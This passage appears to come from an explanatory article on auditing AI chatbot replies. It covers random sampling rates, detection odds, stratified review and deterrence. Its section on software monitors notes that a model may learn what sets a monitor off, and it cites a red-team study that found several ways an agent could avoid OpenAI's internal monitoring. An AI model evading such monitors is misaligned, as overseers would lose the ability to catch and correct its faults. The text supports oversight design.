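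Models sometimes randomize well. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models spread random four-digit PINs almost evenly, and several flipped nearly fair coins in one language but failed in another. A reviewer therefore can't know which wording of her request will work. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models' choices shifted when the researchers listed the same options in a different order, so whoever arranges a list of outputs could influence which ones the model picks.

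A chatbot that can run code may call a proper random generator, which removes the habits. The reviewer still has to check that it ran the code, and outsiders still can't tell how many times she asked.

### What a 5% sample misses

Even a perfectly random draw leaves 95% of the replies unread. If three of all the replies are bad and the reviewer recognises every fault she sees, her chance of finding at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. That chance reaches 95% only when at least 59 replies are bad.

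| Bad replies | Chance of finding at least one, perfect review | Chance if she misses half the faults she reads | Review rate needed for a 95% chance, perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% | 5% |

If a reviewer checks a random 5% of replies and misses half the faults in them, there must be 119 bad replies before she has a 95% chance of catching at least one. Training her to notice more faults can therefore help as much as doubling the sample.

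Rare faults can go unseen for months. If one reply in 10,000 is dangerous, this company sends one about every ten days, but the reviewer will see one only about every 200 days. If a day's sample of 50 has no faults, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). After 30 days of samples with no faults, the upper limit is about 0.2%, or two bad replies a day.

Some harm will occur before the reviewer sees a fault. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects 20 replies a day. On average, the first faulty reply she reads will be the 20th. If she takes two days to read and report it, customers will receive about 40 more in the meantime. That may be tolerable for clumsy wording, but not for an AI agent that deletes records or sends money. The company needs approval or a technical block before each action it can't undo.

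When the purpose is to estimate an error rate, the number of replies read matters more than the percentage. Fifty random replies give about the same margin of error whether the system wrote 1,000 or a million. Deterrence, however, does depend on the percentage. If reviewers read 50 pieces of work in a million, a dishonest contractor faces a 0.005% chance of a check on any one piece, which is unlikely to deter him.

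### A random floor under the reviewer's judgment

The company can use its reviewer's knowledge to set a different review rate for each kind of reply, then let the program pick replies at those rates. Suppose 30 of the day's 1,000 replies promise large refunds, 170 answer complaints and 800 are routine. The reviewer could read all the refund replies, 20% of the complaint replies and 5% of the routine ones, for an average of 104 replies. The program picks them by comparing each reply's value with 1, 0.2 or 0.05, depending on its kind. When the company estimates the total number of faults, each fault found among the routine replies counts as 20.

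The 5% floor keeps any kind of reply from being completely safe from review, but it may be too low to deter cheating. If the reviewer recognises 80% of faults, a bad routine reply has a 4% chance of being caught. By the threshold g/(g + L), that deters a contractor only if his loss from being caught is at least 24 times his gain from getting away with it. With the gain of 1 and loss of 9 from earlier examples, the floor would have to be 12.5%.

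Somebody other than the contractor should decide which group a reply belongs to before the seed is known. The company should also announce any change of rate before the batch it applies to. Otherwise a manager who saw that an embarrassing reply had a value of 0.0495 could cut the rate to 4.9% and drop it from the sample. Contractors who know the rates still can't predict the draw, but they can see where checks are rarest, so the company must be willing to defend its lowest rate.

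If the reviewer finds something worrying, she can immediately read more replies and report them separately. She can then raise the sampling rate from the next batch onward. Raising it from 5% to 10% still selects every reply that the lower rate would have selected, because any value below 0.05 is also below 0.10.

### If software can read everything

The strongest objection to sampling is that software can now check every output. OpenAI (2026) reports in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it monitors every evaluation and every reward-based training run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a monitor reads all 1,000 replies and has an independent 60% chance of recognising each bad one. If three replies are bad, the monitor has a 94% chance of catching at least one, compared with 14% for a flawless person who reads 5% of the replies. The monitor can also stop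 a reply before it is sent. A company that can afford such a monitor should use it rather than rely on human sampling alone.

That calculation fails when the monitor's mistakes have a common cause. If it can't recognise a certain kind of fault, it will miss all 59 examples as easily as one, while the person has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A model or a contractor may also learn what sets the monitor off, but can't use past draws to predict which reply will be drawn next. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several ways an agent could avoid it (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI was not yet monitoring the reward-based training runs when that testing began.

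Human sampling is therefore most useful for measuring what the monitor misses. If 1% of replies are faulty and the monitor catches 60% of those, about 0.4% of the replies it passes are still faulty. A person who reads 50 passed replies a day and recognises every fault will find a faulty reply about every five days. After a few months the company will have a rough estimate of the monitor's miss rate and real examples for improving the monitor.

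### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, covers who is responsible for checking but not how to draw a sample. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires a company to assign responsibility for assessing how well it manages systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company decides who does the work and how to organise it, so it could apparently meet this commitment with samples picked by hand. Accountants' standards for testing company records also permit haphazard selection.

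Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team that reports to the board and has access to the company's records. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. An audit of the surrounding systems would test, among other things, whether the logs capture what they should, which hashing a log can't prove. The same auditors could recalculate a few past samples from the published seeds and compare them with the reviewer's records. That would take a few minutes per batch and would expose any reply she was supposed to read but didn't.
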